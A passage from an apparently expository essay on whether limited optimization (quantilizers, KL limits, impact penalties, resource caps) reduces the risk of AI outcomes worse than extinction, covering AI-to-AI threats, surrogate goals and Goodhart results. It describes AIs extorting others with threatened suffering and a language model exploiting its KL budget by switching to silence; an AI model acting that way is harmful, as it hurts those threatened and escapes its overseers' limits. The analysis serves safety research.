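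Flipping the sign can also undo the other limits. "Make at least one car pink" is a small goal, but its opposite is "make sure that no car is ever pink", which gives an AI a reason to control every car and everyone who might paint one. That could lead to extinction, but not to torment. An impact penalty is even more fragile if it is part of the flipped objective, because it becomes a reward for changing the world as much as possible. A resource cap outside the AI's objective would survive the flip and limit how much torment the AI could cause, but the AI would still cause as much as its resources allowed.

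### Threats

An AI that is indifferent to suffering may still have a use for it if another agent wants to prevent it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wants resources that belong to an AI with human values. It might threaten to create suffering minds unless the other AI hands the resources over. An effective threat takes few resources to carry out and involves something the victim hates, so the threatener has a reason to look for the states the victim most wants to avoid. This contradicts the premise that an AI with a simple goal has no reason to create suffering.

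Such threats depend largely on the victim's values. Gloor notes in a later essay that only an AI with aligned values can provoke one. Sotala and Gloor also warn about backup goals, which take over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. Even if the backup goal is as good-sounding as "reduce suffering", other AIs could create suffering to make the AI do what they want.

Threats like this can be carried out even when both sides would be better off with a deal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives an example in which two AIs compete for the same resources. Each can irrevocably instruct a successor to demand 60%, but the other needs time to verify the instruction, so both might lock in their demands before seeing that the other has done the same. The demands would then add up to 120%, neither successor could back down, and a war that neither side wanted would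 follow. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, describes suffering that AIs deliberately create in conflicts as the Center on Long-Term Risk's main concern.

Punishment is a simpler route because the suffering is intended. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a ruler with advanced technology could act on that belief for a very long time. Training might also give AIs vengeful tendencies.

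Threats don't require a particularly strong search, since a threatener with a model of the victim's values already knows what would hurt the victim most. The resources a threat requires probably depend on the stakes. To make an AI give up a galaxy, a threatener may have to threaten suffering on a similar scale, whereas a dispute over a data center should lead to smaller threats. Capping every party's resources would therefore keep the threats small, but capping only the victim's would not stop a powerful threatener.

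### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

One reply to threats leaves all three limits alone and changes what the threatener has reason to attack. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky came up with a similar one independently. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) explains it with an agent called Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can now say "Give me money or I'll make the sphere". Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a sphere instead of killing her.

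Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work:

- The new goal mustn't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her. A platinum sphere of an exact size is a good choice because such spheres almost never occur.
- It mustn't overlap with what she already cares about. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals at once.
- Threateners have to believe that she cares about the sphere. This is awkward because, once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret.
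- Threatening her should become neither more nor less attractive. If the change makes threats pay better, she will face more of them. If it makes them pay worse, threateners might punish her for it, and they would aim the punishment at her original goals.

The last condition is hard to meet because platinum spheres can become easier or harder to make while murder stays equally difficult. Also, if Alice's relatives each choose a different surrogate goal, a threatener who wants to pressure the whole family may go back to threatening her life.

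Yudkowsky's objection to his own version was that a clever AI would drop the decoy when it built a successor. Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its new goals, or could follow a decision theory under which it chooses the best overall policy and sticks to it. An AI following such a decision theory would take threats against the sphere seriously without having to change its goals. Baumann doesn't claim to have solved the problem completely.

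The first experiments with language models are encouraging but limited. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In each one, somebody threatens either to harm the user, for example by spending $100 on negative advertisements, or simply to burn the same amount of their own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often. They compared four methods:

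1. Explain surrogate goals to the model in a prompt and ask it to adopt one.
2. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on examples of the desired responses.
3. Ask the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the equivalent ordinary threat and respond to the translation, with a fresh context for each step.
4. Do the same, but fine-tune a model for the translation step.

The fresh contexts keep the responding model from learning that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning matched the desired behavior most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the prompt alone did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations in which money might burn, it changed the models' behavior by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. An agent with worse side effects might waste resources campaigning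 against art installations that burn banknotes.

Before the researchers adjusted their prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The models could only give in or refuse, and the experiment had no live threatener, so it didn't test whether a threatener would switch targets. The researchers did their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

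Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Another is to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs that can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers a safe Pareto improvement that leaves it no worse off than if it had fully conceded. The two AIs that each demanded 60% would then each get at least the equivalent of 40%.

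DiGiovanni expects AIs to use such arrangements by default but thinks this is far from certain. An AI might avoid them for fear that its opponents will demand more once conflict does less damage. Developers could also rule the arrangements out by accident, for example with a sensible-sounding rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. Under that rule, an AI could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve it.

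### Rivals that expand

A limit on one AI doesn't bind the others. Suppose a hundred AIs start with equal resources, and 99 obey a cap that keeps them at that level while one doubles its resources every year. After seven years, the uncapped AI has more than all the others combined. Its developers needn't be malicious or even unusually reckless. The AIs that obey the limit lose out to the one that ignores it, so the future ends up reflecting that AI's goals.

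Sotala and Gloor discuss how competition could lead to suffering that nobody wants. Bostrom imagines a future economy in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work constantly. Happy copies might not be the most productive. If anxious ones worked harder, companies that used happy ones might go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that his optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing.

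Competition could also increase the number of minds. Gloor's later essay suggests that AIs competing with other intelligent agents would have to model their rivals constantly and react under time pressure, and that abilities like these may be relevant to the development of sentience. An AI with no rivals might need fewer programs with these abilities.

Sotala and Gloor cite an optimistic reply from Ben West, who argues that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy" and tolerate cruelty when it is the most efficient way to get what they want. Machines reduced the demand for forced labor by doing the work more efficiently, and efficiency may end other cruel practices too. West admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since efficiency could also favor suffering, as in game worlds full of sentient characters.

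The better reply is to limit everyone. That requires either an agreement whose parties can check on one another or an AI powerful enough to enforce the limit. Gloor's low-impact AI was meant to help by preventing arms races, but an AI that can stop every other developer from expanding isn't weak in any ordinary sense. An AI with narrow goals and enough power for this one job may be possible, but its safety would depend mainly on its goals.

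### Oppression on one planet

The oppressed Earth scenario poses a different challenge to the argument, because it is worse than extinction but needs only one planet. The regime still needs surveillance, weapons and a government that keeps control.

An AI that does exactly what its user wants could help bring about an outcome worse than extinction. DiGiovanni warns that progress in alignment might give malevolent people control of a powerful technology. Psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together, so people who want to hurt others may be unusually good at gaining power. Even once machines do every job better than people and there is no economic reason to keep slaves, a ruler might still keep them out of cruelty, revenge or a wish to dominate.

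A weak AI might also leave people alive in such a world because it needs them to run the power plants. A very capable AI could kill everyone and use robots instead. Until the weak AI can build those robots, it may keep its human workers under tight control to protect itself. Its limited capability could therefore sometimes lead to oppression instead of extinction.

The AI project described earlier had a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing the universe of torment. Suppose limiting its search lowers these chances to 5% and 0.001%, but a fifth of the prevented extinctions become a permanently oppressed Earth, which then has a 1% chance. The universe of torment is now a hundred times less likely, but the total chance of an outcome worse than extinction has risen about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1.001%. In this example, the hopeful claim holds for the most severe outcomes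 but not for outcomes worse than extinction as a whole.

Most people who compare outcomes by total suffering would still accept the trade. Even if the regime lasts for millions of generations, five billion unhappy people are very few next to the 10^25 minds that one star might support. Someone who cares most about people alive today could reasonably disagree, because those people and their children would live under the regime.

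Many people under a permanent tyranny might still find their lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum residents in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son and her marriage. But the study mostly measured satisfaction, not freedom from negative feelings, and other research suggests that people adapt less fully to misfortunes such as disability and widowhood than to good events. A regime that wanted people to suffer could also prevent the small pleasures that made life bearable in Calcutta.

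The strongest reply is that the oppression may not be permanent. A weak AI might help a dictator take power but be unable to keep a regime going for millions of years against rebellion, succession struggles and its own breakdowns. If the regime falls and a good civilization follows, the total value of the future may still be positive. Limits on AI might therefore make oppression less durable even if they don't prevent it. But this works only if the limits outlast the regime, and a ruler with nobody left to object could remove them, settle space and extend the harm from one planet to an astronomical scale.

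The table compares how the limits fare against each kind of counterexample.

| | Limit on search | Limit on the size of the goal | Resource cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By-products** | Helps little unless it prevents expansion, since the AI never looks for suffering | Can backfire if the AI still searches at full strength and has no cap | Works well while it holds |
| **Near misses** | Works well against SignFlip if the base distribution is safe; less well against MisconfiguredMinds | Helps if the goal avoids human values, but flipping a small goal can make it a large one | Makes the disaster smaller but doesn't change what the AI wants |
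| **Threats and competition** | Helps if it restrains the threatener; on the victim alone, it does little | Gives an AI less reason to fight over resources, but doesn't bind its rivals | Keeps conflicts small if it covers everyone; otherwise favors rivals that expand |
| **Oppression on Earth** | May turn some extinctions into oppression, though perhaps less lasting | Does little if a cruel ruler chooses the goal | Does little unless very strict, since one planet is enough |

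## Mathematical results on limited optimization and rare, very large harms

Under Taylor's quantilizer, no action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Whether this helps more against a worse-than-extinction outcome than against extinction depends mainly on how rare each was in the base distribution, not on *q*.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution *D*, and let *U* be the proxy objective, which gives every action a score. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest score and chooses only among the top ones, taking just enough of them for their base probabilities to total at least *q*. It divides each of these base probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1. If the total exceeds *q*, the lowest-ranked of these actions gets only the probability left over by the others.

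When *q* is 1, the quantilizer samples its actions from the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability in the base distribution.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the third has a probability of 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer gets the highest score although it is the worst. Sampling from the base distribution gives an average quality of 0.74, and maximizing the proxy gives 0.4.

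On the same numbers, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 takes all of the worst answer's 2% and 48 of the best answer's 49 percentage points, then doubles both. It gives the best answer 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. With *q* at 0.02 or below, it always gives the worst answer, like the maximizer.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the guarantee in a few lines. Write *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. An action above the cutoff gets exactly *D*(*a*)/*q*, and an action below it gets zero. The action at the cutoff gets the leftover, which can't be more than *D*(*a*)/*q*, because the base probabilities down to and including that action add up to at least *q*. So for every action:

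*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is zero or more and which the proxy ignores. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over all actions. Since each *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, this sum is at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by *q*. If *c*(*a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to extinction, then the quantilizer's probability of causing extinction is at most the base distribution's probability divided by *q*.

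The base rate of harm has to include everything that follows from an action. One old objection to AIs that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing over to a maximizer is bizarre in the base distribution. But if one human plan in 1,000 involves building a maximizer, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 might build one one time in ten. This is a realistic concern because engineers build optimizers fairly often.

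### When the guarantee is the best available

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same constraint. Suppose designers require that an AI's expected harm never exceed 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base distribution, wherever the hidden harms lie. All of the harm might come from one action, so the AI can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The AI then gets the highest average proxy score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

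If an AI gives any probability to an action that the base distribution never takes, there is no limit on the harm it could cause, because the hidden harm from that action could be any size. Carey points out that this also rules out some natural compromises, such as an AI that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behavior. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has a base probability of zero, so there is no guaranteed limit on the harm this AI could cause.

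Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games and extended Taylor's results to other assumptions about what the proxy leaves out. In this setup, the true value of an action is *U* + *I*, where *U* is the proxy and *I* is the part that designers failed to specify. Under the base distribution, *I* averages at least −*k*.

- If *I* can never exceed some ceiling *c*, a quantilizer's true performance averages at least its proxy score minus *k*/*q* minus (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*. No other strategy has a better guarantee. In Taylor's original case, *c* is zero, so the unspecified part can only be a cost.
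- If *I* has a floor but no ceiling, the best guarantee comes either from maximizing the proxy or from imitating the base distribution exactly. A quantilizer in between the two has no advantage.
- If *I* has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

The last case may be the most realistic for a powerful AI. Suppose half of a government's routine decisions happen to prevent wars and the other half happen to provoke them, so the effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer that favored the wrong half would keep the harm without the benefit that had offset it. The guarantee about total value fails, but the cap on probabilities still holds, so no event becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. That cap is the more useful guarantee anyway for someone worried mainly about one terrible kind of outcome.

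### Two rare catastrophes

Suppose that an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing extinction and a one in a trillion chance of causing a severe outcome, such as a galaxy full of torment. Compare a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 to a maximizer that we assume would cause extinction half the time and the severe outcome one time in 1,000.

| | Extinction | Severe outcome |
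|---|---|---|
| **Base distribution** | 10^-6 | 10^-12 |
| **Highest possible with the quantilizer** | 10^-4 | 10^-10 |
| **Maximizer (assumed)** | 0.5 | 10^-3 |
| **Reduction, at least** | 5,000-fold | 10,000,000-fold |

The guaranteed reduction is 2,000 times larger for the severe outcome than for extinction, which fits the hopeful claim very well. But the quantilizer treats both outcomes the same way, multiplying each base probability by at most 100. The factor of 2,000 comes from the other rows. Extinction is a million times likelier than the severe outcome in the base distribution but only 500 times likelier for the maximizer (1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000). Changing *q* to 0.1 makes both reductions ten times larger, so the factor stays at 2,000.

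So the result is very sensitive to the base rates. If the severe outcome has a base probability of 10^-9, its cap is 10^-7 and the guaranteed reduction is 10,000-fold, only twice the guaranteed reduction for extinction. At 10^-8, the guaranteed reduction is 1,000-fold, so the quantilizer's guarantee is stronger against extinction than against the severe outcome. These are minimum reductions, and a quantilizer whose proxy ranks both catastrophes near the bottom would cause neither.

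Nobody knows the real base rates. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a trillion decisions, you would have to watch about three trillion decisions without seeing it. If everyone alive made one decision a day, that would take about a year. But hardly any of those people could cause either catastrophe if they tried, and the relevant base rate is for humanlike actions taken by something far more powerful than a human.

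Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designers want. For an AI that writes and runs a company's software, they guess that this might be millions of terabytes. Random or simple behavior is safe in their model, because doing great damage requires competence.

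That supports a high probability for the extinction column but is less helpful for the severe one. In this model, a "catastrophe" is an outcome with a value close to zero, roughly what you would get if an AI with an arbitrary goal rearranged the world. Marklund and colleagues remark that an AI maximizing the exact opposite of human preferences would typically do far worse, but they set that case aside. They also assume that nearly all outcomes have a value close to zero, so we can't use their theorems to estimate how rare the much worse ones are.

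### Weighing the harms

Even after a ten-million-fold reduction, the severe outcome may still account for most of the expected loss. Suppose the severe outcome is as bad as 10^12 extinctions. At the quantilizer's caps, the expected loss is 10^-4 extinctions from extinction itself and 10^-10 × 10^12, or 100 extinctions, from the severe outcome. The severe outcome therefore accounts for all but about a millionth of the total.

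The quantilizer is far better than the maximizer, whose expected loss is about a billion extinctions, but the bound still allows an expected loss as bad as a hundred certain extinctions. Following the base distribution with no optimization has an expected loss of one extinction. For the two risks to be equal under the caps, the severe outcome would need a base probability of 10^-18.

For the classical utilitarian who counts torment as only about twice as bad as extinction, torment adds almost nothing to the total, and the quantilizer is valuable mostly because it prevents extinction.

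The guarantee caps the expected cost at 100 times the base cost, so it gives no protection if the base cost is infinite. This would happen if harms had no maximum size and each thousandfold increase in harm came with only a hundredfold drop in base probability. Each size would then add ten times as much to the expected cost as the one before. The finite matter and energy within an AI's reach would limit the size of harms, and a resource cap would set a lower limit.

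### Many decisions in a row

The discussion so far covers a single decision. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. If an AI makes *n* decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely as under the base distribution. With *q* at 0.01, three decisions can raise a sequence's probability from 10^-6 to 1, and six can raise it from 10^-12 to 1.

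Separate risks only add up, as they did for the quantilizer with its sign flipped. A thousand decisions, each with its risk capped at 10^-10, have a total risk of at most 10^-7, which is still about 100 times the risk under the base distribution.

Limiting optimization on each action can fail to prevent harms that no single action causes. For example, suppose a safe has forty switches, and the base distribution sets each one by a coin toss. Only one combination opens the safe, and its probability is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. An AI with *q* at 0.5 for each switch can set every switch to the position its proxy favors. If those positions form the right combination, the safe opens every time, even though each switch setting had a base probability of one half.

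A quantilizer that works one step at a time may lose its protection against outcomes worse than extinction faster than its protection against extinction. Filling a galaxy with suffering probably takes many more steps than engineering a deadly disease, and each step could look ordinary. Mild optimizers might take some of those steps anyway, since Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision rules besides maximization tend to favor keeping options open. This comparison with extinction is only a guess, and "number of steps" is hard to define.

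An AI can avoid the problem by quantilizing its whole plan at once, but it will perform worse. Suppose an AI makes two decisions, and random choices would give each a score evenly spread between 0 and 1, for an average total of 1. If the AI picks from the top eighth each time, its average total rises to about 1.88, but some pairs of actions become 64 times likelier. If it picks from the top eighth of all pairs, no pair becomes more than 8 times likelier, and the average total is about 1.67. Over thousands of decisions, the difference in performance would be huge, because an AI that could make any lifetime plan at most 100 times likelier would hardly improve on human choices at any particular moment.

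### Limiting the average departure

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with KL divergence instead. During training, they reward the model for high proxy scores and penalize it for departing from the model they started with. To calculate the divergence, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become, and average these logarithms over what the AI now does:

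KL = sum of *P*(*a*) × ln(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*))

Here *P*(*a*) is the new probability of action *a*. A moderate limit of this kind can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is some proxy and some gentle amount of optimization that works better than no optimization, even when the proxy contains very little information about what designers want. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

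*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the pattern with an exact model of five possible outputs. With one proxy, true reward rises from about 0.31 to 0.67 as optimization gets stronger, then falls to 0.40. With another proxy, true reward falls from the start, even under best-of-*n* selection, in which the AI draws *n* outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-*n*, much like a quantilizer, can make an output at most *n* times likelier, but this limit doesn't help when a bad output was already common.

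Limiting KL divergence protects less well against very rare harms than quantilizing does. KL divergence is an average, so an action that the AI seldom takes adds little to it, even if the action was much less likely before optimization.

Suppose an AI follows the base distribution 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time causes the severe outcome, which has a base probability of 10^-12. That makes the outcome a billion times more likely. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, but this outcome has a weight of only 0.001 in the average, so it contributes about 0.021 nats. The other outcomes become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.001 nats. A departure of about 0.02 nats is therefore enough to raise the probability from one in a trillion to one in 1,000. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can depart from its base distribution by 4.6 nats, more than 200 times as much, but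 can't raise this outcome's probability above 10^-10.

This greatly weakens the hopeful claim. The same budget of 0.02 nats would let the AI raise the probability of extinction from 10^-6 to about 0.28%. Extinction was a million times more likely than the severe outcome in the base distribution, but under this budget their highest possible probabilities differ by less than a factor of three. Compared with the assumed maximizer, the KL limit guarantees a roughly 180-fold reduction in the chance of extinction but does not guarantee any reduction in the chance of the severe outcome. To hold the severe outcome at 10^-10 through a KL limit alone, designers would have to set the budget at around 4 × 10^-10 nats, which would rule out almost any useful optimization.

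An AI would use its budget this way only if the proxy rewarded doing so. If torment gets a low or ordinary score, the AI can raise its average score more by using the 0.02 nats on something else. An outcome it pursues only once in 1,000 times must also score extremely high to change the average much. So we need to know how high the proxy's rarest scores can go.

### Light and heavy tails

In a light-tailed distribution, very high scores become rare at least exponentially fast, meaning that each extra point makes them rarer by at least some constant factor. Adult height is roughly light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very high scores become rare more slowly, and a single extreme case can outweigh all the others, as often happens with financial returns.

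*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about the difference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

1. If the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, then for any average score you like and any KL budget above zero, some strategy within the budget reaches that average.
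2. If the distribution is light-tailed, a limited KL budget also limits the average score, and as the budget shrinks to zero, the average returns to the base level.

The first theorem is proved by moving a little probability to outcomes that score above some very high value, *x*. To raise the average score by about 10, the AI has to aim for these outcomes with a probability of about 10/*x*. Suppose the base probability of scoring above *x* is 1/*x*^3. If *x* is a million, the AI aims for such an outcome once in 100,000 tries, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.0003 nats. If *x* is a billion, the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat. The divergence falls as *x* grows because the AI needs these outcomes less often, while the log of the factor by which it raises their probability grows only slowly.

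This method fails when the tail is light. If the base probability of scoring above *x* is e^-*x*, both cases require about 10 nats of optimization.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" in their paper's title for a milder failure than the word suggests. Under the conditions they describe, the AI gets an enormous proxy score but is no more useful than the base model, so the optimization is wasted. The result would be a disaster if the rare outcomes that earn enormous scores were themselves terrible, which the theorems neither assume nor rule out.

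El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the proxy's error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of true value. In one of their cases, large errors tend to occur where true value is low, and optimizing the proxy drives true value down to its minimum. That minimum is zero, so even this model excludes outcomes with negative value.

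Kwa and colleagues are fairly cautious about how likely this is in practice. The theorem shows that bad strategies exist within the budget, but training may well find other strategies instead. They examined two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. In one calculation, if 1% of an AI's answers were the highest-scoring text they had found, the AI would use more than 13 nats and gain almost no reward. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward signals might be different.

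Optimizing a proxy can also fail when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality but vary much more for middling options. The highest scores then go to middling options whose errors happen to be large and positive.

Designers can rule out heavy tails by setting a maximum and minimum score. This would be a mistake for a stock-trading AI, which would then have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one. It is less clear whether it would be a mistake for an AI that might cause a severe outcome, because giving extinction and torment the same minimum score has the same advantages and drawbacks as Yudkowsky's single "bad" label.

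### Bits and short descriptions

If each halving of a probability counts as one bit, extinction, with a base probability of 10^-6, is about 20 bits from certainty, and the severe outcome, with a base probability of 10^-12, is about 40. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 can cover at most 6.6 of those bits in one decision, which leaves extinction at least 13 bits short of certainty and the severe outcome at least 33. The claim that the worst futures are narrow targets is then about how many more bits they need than extinction does, and the argument depends on that difference being large.

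Bits can also measure the length of a description, and one objection to quantilizers uses them this way. Suppose the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, so that each extra bit of description halves a strategy's probability. The objection is that a quantilizer is then practically the same as a perfect optimizer that has to write its strategy in a limited number of bits.

The argument works in both directions:

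- The best strategy that fits into *n* bits has a base probability of roughly 2^-*n*. A quantilizer with *q* set at about that level will therefore do at least as well on the proxy as this strategy would.
- Conversely, write out a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in every 2^*n* of them belongs to the top 2^-*n* by proxy score, so the first such strategy on the list has a position number of around *n* bits. The restricted optimizer can just write down that number, with a short instruction to look it up.

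A limit on description length isn't very reassuring, because short instructions, such as "run the program in that file" or a minus sign in front of a formula for human values, can have vast consequences.

The objection is weaker than it looks against a quantilizer that starts from real human behavior. The equivalence holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits, and if that number is 50, it far exceeds the 6.6 bits that a *q* of 0.01 allows. The two agents also match only in proxy score, and the quantilizer chooses at random among many good strategies instead of searching for a particular one. Most importantly, people don't choose actions by description length, so an instruction to run the file remains improbable if nobody would ever run it, even if the instruction is short.

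An AI would probably have to learn its base distribution from examples, and a learner doesn't know what people would never do. Suppose you have watched a coin land many times, sometimes heads and sometimes tails. If it is fair, the chance that the next forty tosses are all heads is about one in a trillion. But if you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will swap it for a two-headed coin, the chance of forty heads is also about one in a million. You wouldn't raise the probability of a particular random-looking sequence in this way, because no simple mechanism would produce it. An open-minded learner gives extra probability to simple patterns, including ones that have never occurred.

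In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about KL limits. They consider an ideal imitator, which keeps every hypothesis about human behavior that fits the data and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. One such hypothesis is that people will act normally until a certain event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximizes the AI's reward. Past data can't refute this because the event has never happened, and the hypothesis takes only a few more bits to describe than the hypothesis that people will carry on as before.

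An AI with a KL limit can therefore wait for the event and then switch to an almost perfect reward-maximizing strategy, with a KL divergence set by those few extra bits. This is true however safely people behaved in the data. More data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, but Cohen and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model. They trained it to play a teacher, rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and gave it a total KL budget of 20 nats per conversation. The model used much of the budget early to switch to saying nothing, and the student's replies became empty and neutral. Staying silent then used almost none of the remaining budget. The result was harmless, but as in the theory, a small KL budget was enough for the model to adopt and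 keep up a simple behavior that human teachers hardly ever show. A limit on total variation, another standard measure of the distance between distributions, can be worse, because the only actions that become likelier are the ones that maximize the reward, even if the imitation of people is perfect.

The 10^-12 in the worked example could therefore be much too low for the severe outcome. An ideal imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to anything that takes only 20 extra bits to describe, however unthinkable people would find it. If the severe outcome and extinction have descriptions of similar length, their base rates will be similar, and the disproportion disappears for a quantilizer as well.

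Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about human behavior that is still reasonably plausible. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the AI asks a person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that with such an imitator, events that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely. Cohen and colleagues add that keeping an AI within a given KL distance of the pessimistic imitator also keeps it within that distance of the people the imitator copies, as long as the true account of their behavior is among the plausible hypotheses.

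They had no practical way to compute such an imitator, and an AI that relied on one would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer. The AI would also need more than a KL limit. If people would never do something, the pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero, and no finite KL budget can raise that. But if people would do it once in a trillion times, 0.02 nats could still be enough to make it happen once in 1,000. A quantilizer's cap would therefore be the safer limit to combine with the imitator.

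## Proposals to limit impact and resources, and what they leave open

A quantilizer restricts how an AI chooses its actions, regardless of their effects on the world. Impact penalties and resource caps are meant to limit those effects without restricting how hard the AI searches.

### How an impact penalty works

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

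*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the AI's score on its task, *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, and *μ* sets the penalty for each unit of change. The proposal caps *u* but not *R*, so that success at the task can never outweigh the penalty for an enormous change. Designers then have to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation and a weight.

The baseline is the world against which the AI measures its effects. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they propose sending the "on" signal through something that has a tiny chance of blocking it, such as an unstable gas. The AI can then compare what it expects if the signal got through with what it expects if the signal was blocked.

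The measure of deviation is harder to choose, because everything an AI does moves atoms and some small changes grow. Suppose an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this decides a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as a large impact, since almost anything could have tipped the result, so they compare probabilities. In one version, designers describe the world through billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

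Designers could set the weight *μ* by starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe. After a million steps in which nothing happens, the next might take *μ* past the useful range and into the dangerous one. There may be no useful range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and later AI research.

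One proposal for getting useful work out of a low-impact AI is to exempt particular results from the limit on impact. For example, the AI might recommend one of a thousand stocks, with its impact measured against a world in which a random recommendation turned out to be the best. If all goes well, the AI makes that lucky outcome more likely without changing much else.

### Measuring what an AI could do

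Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by changes in the AI's own abilities. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI extra goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after taking that action and after doing nothing for that step. It adds up the sizes of these differences, whether gains or losses, and divides by the total of the estimates for doing nothing. The method then multiplies the result by a weight *λ* and subtracts it from the task reward.

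Suppose a factory robot has to deliver a part, and its three extra goals involve a vase, some crates and the floor. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

| Option | Task reward | Attainable on the extra goals | Scaled change | Score if *λ* = 0.67 | Score if *λ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 0.9 | 9, 10, 9 | 2/30 | **0.86** | 0.86 |
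| Smash the vase | 1 | 0, 10, 10 | 10/30 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
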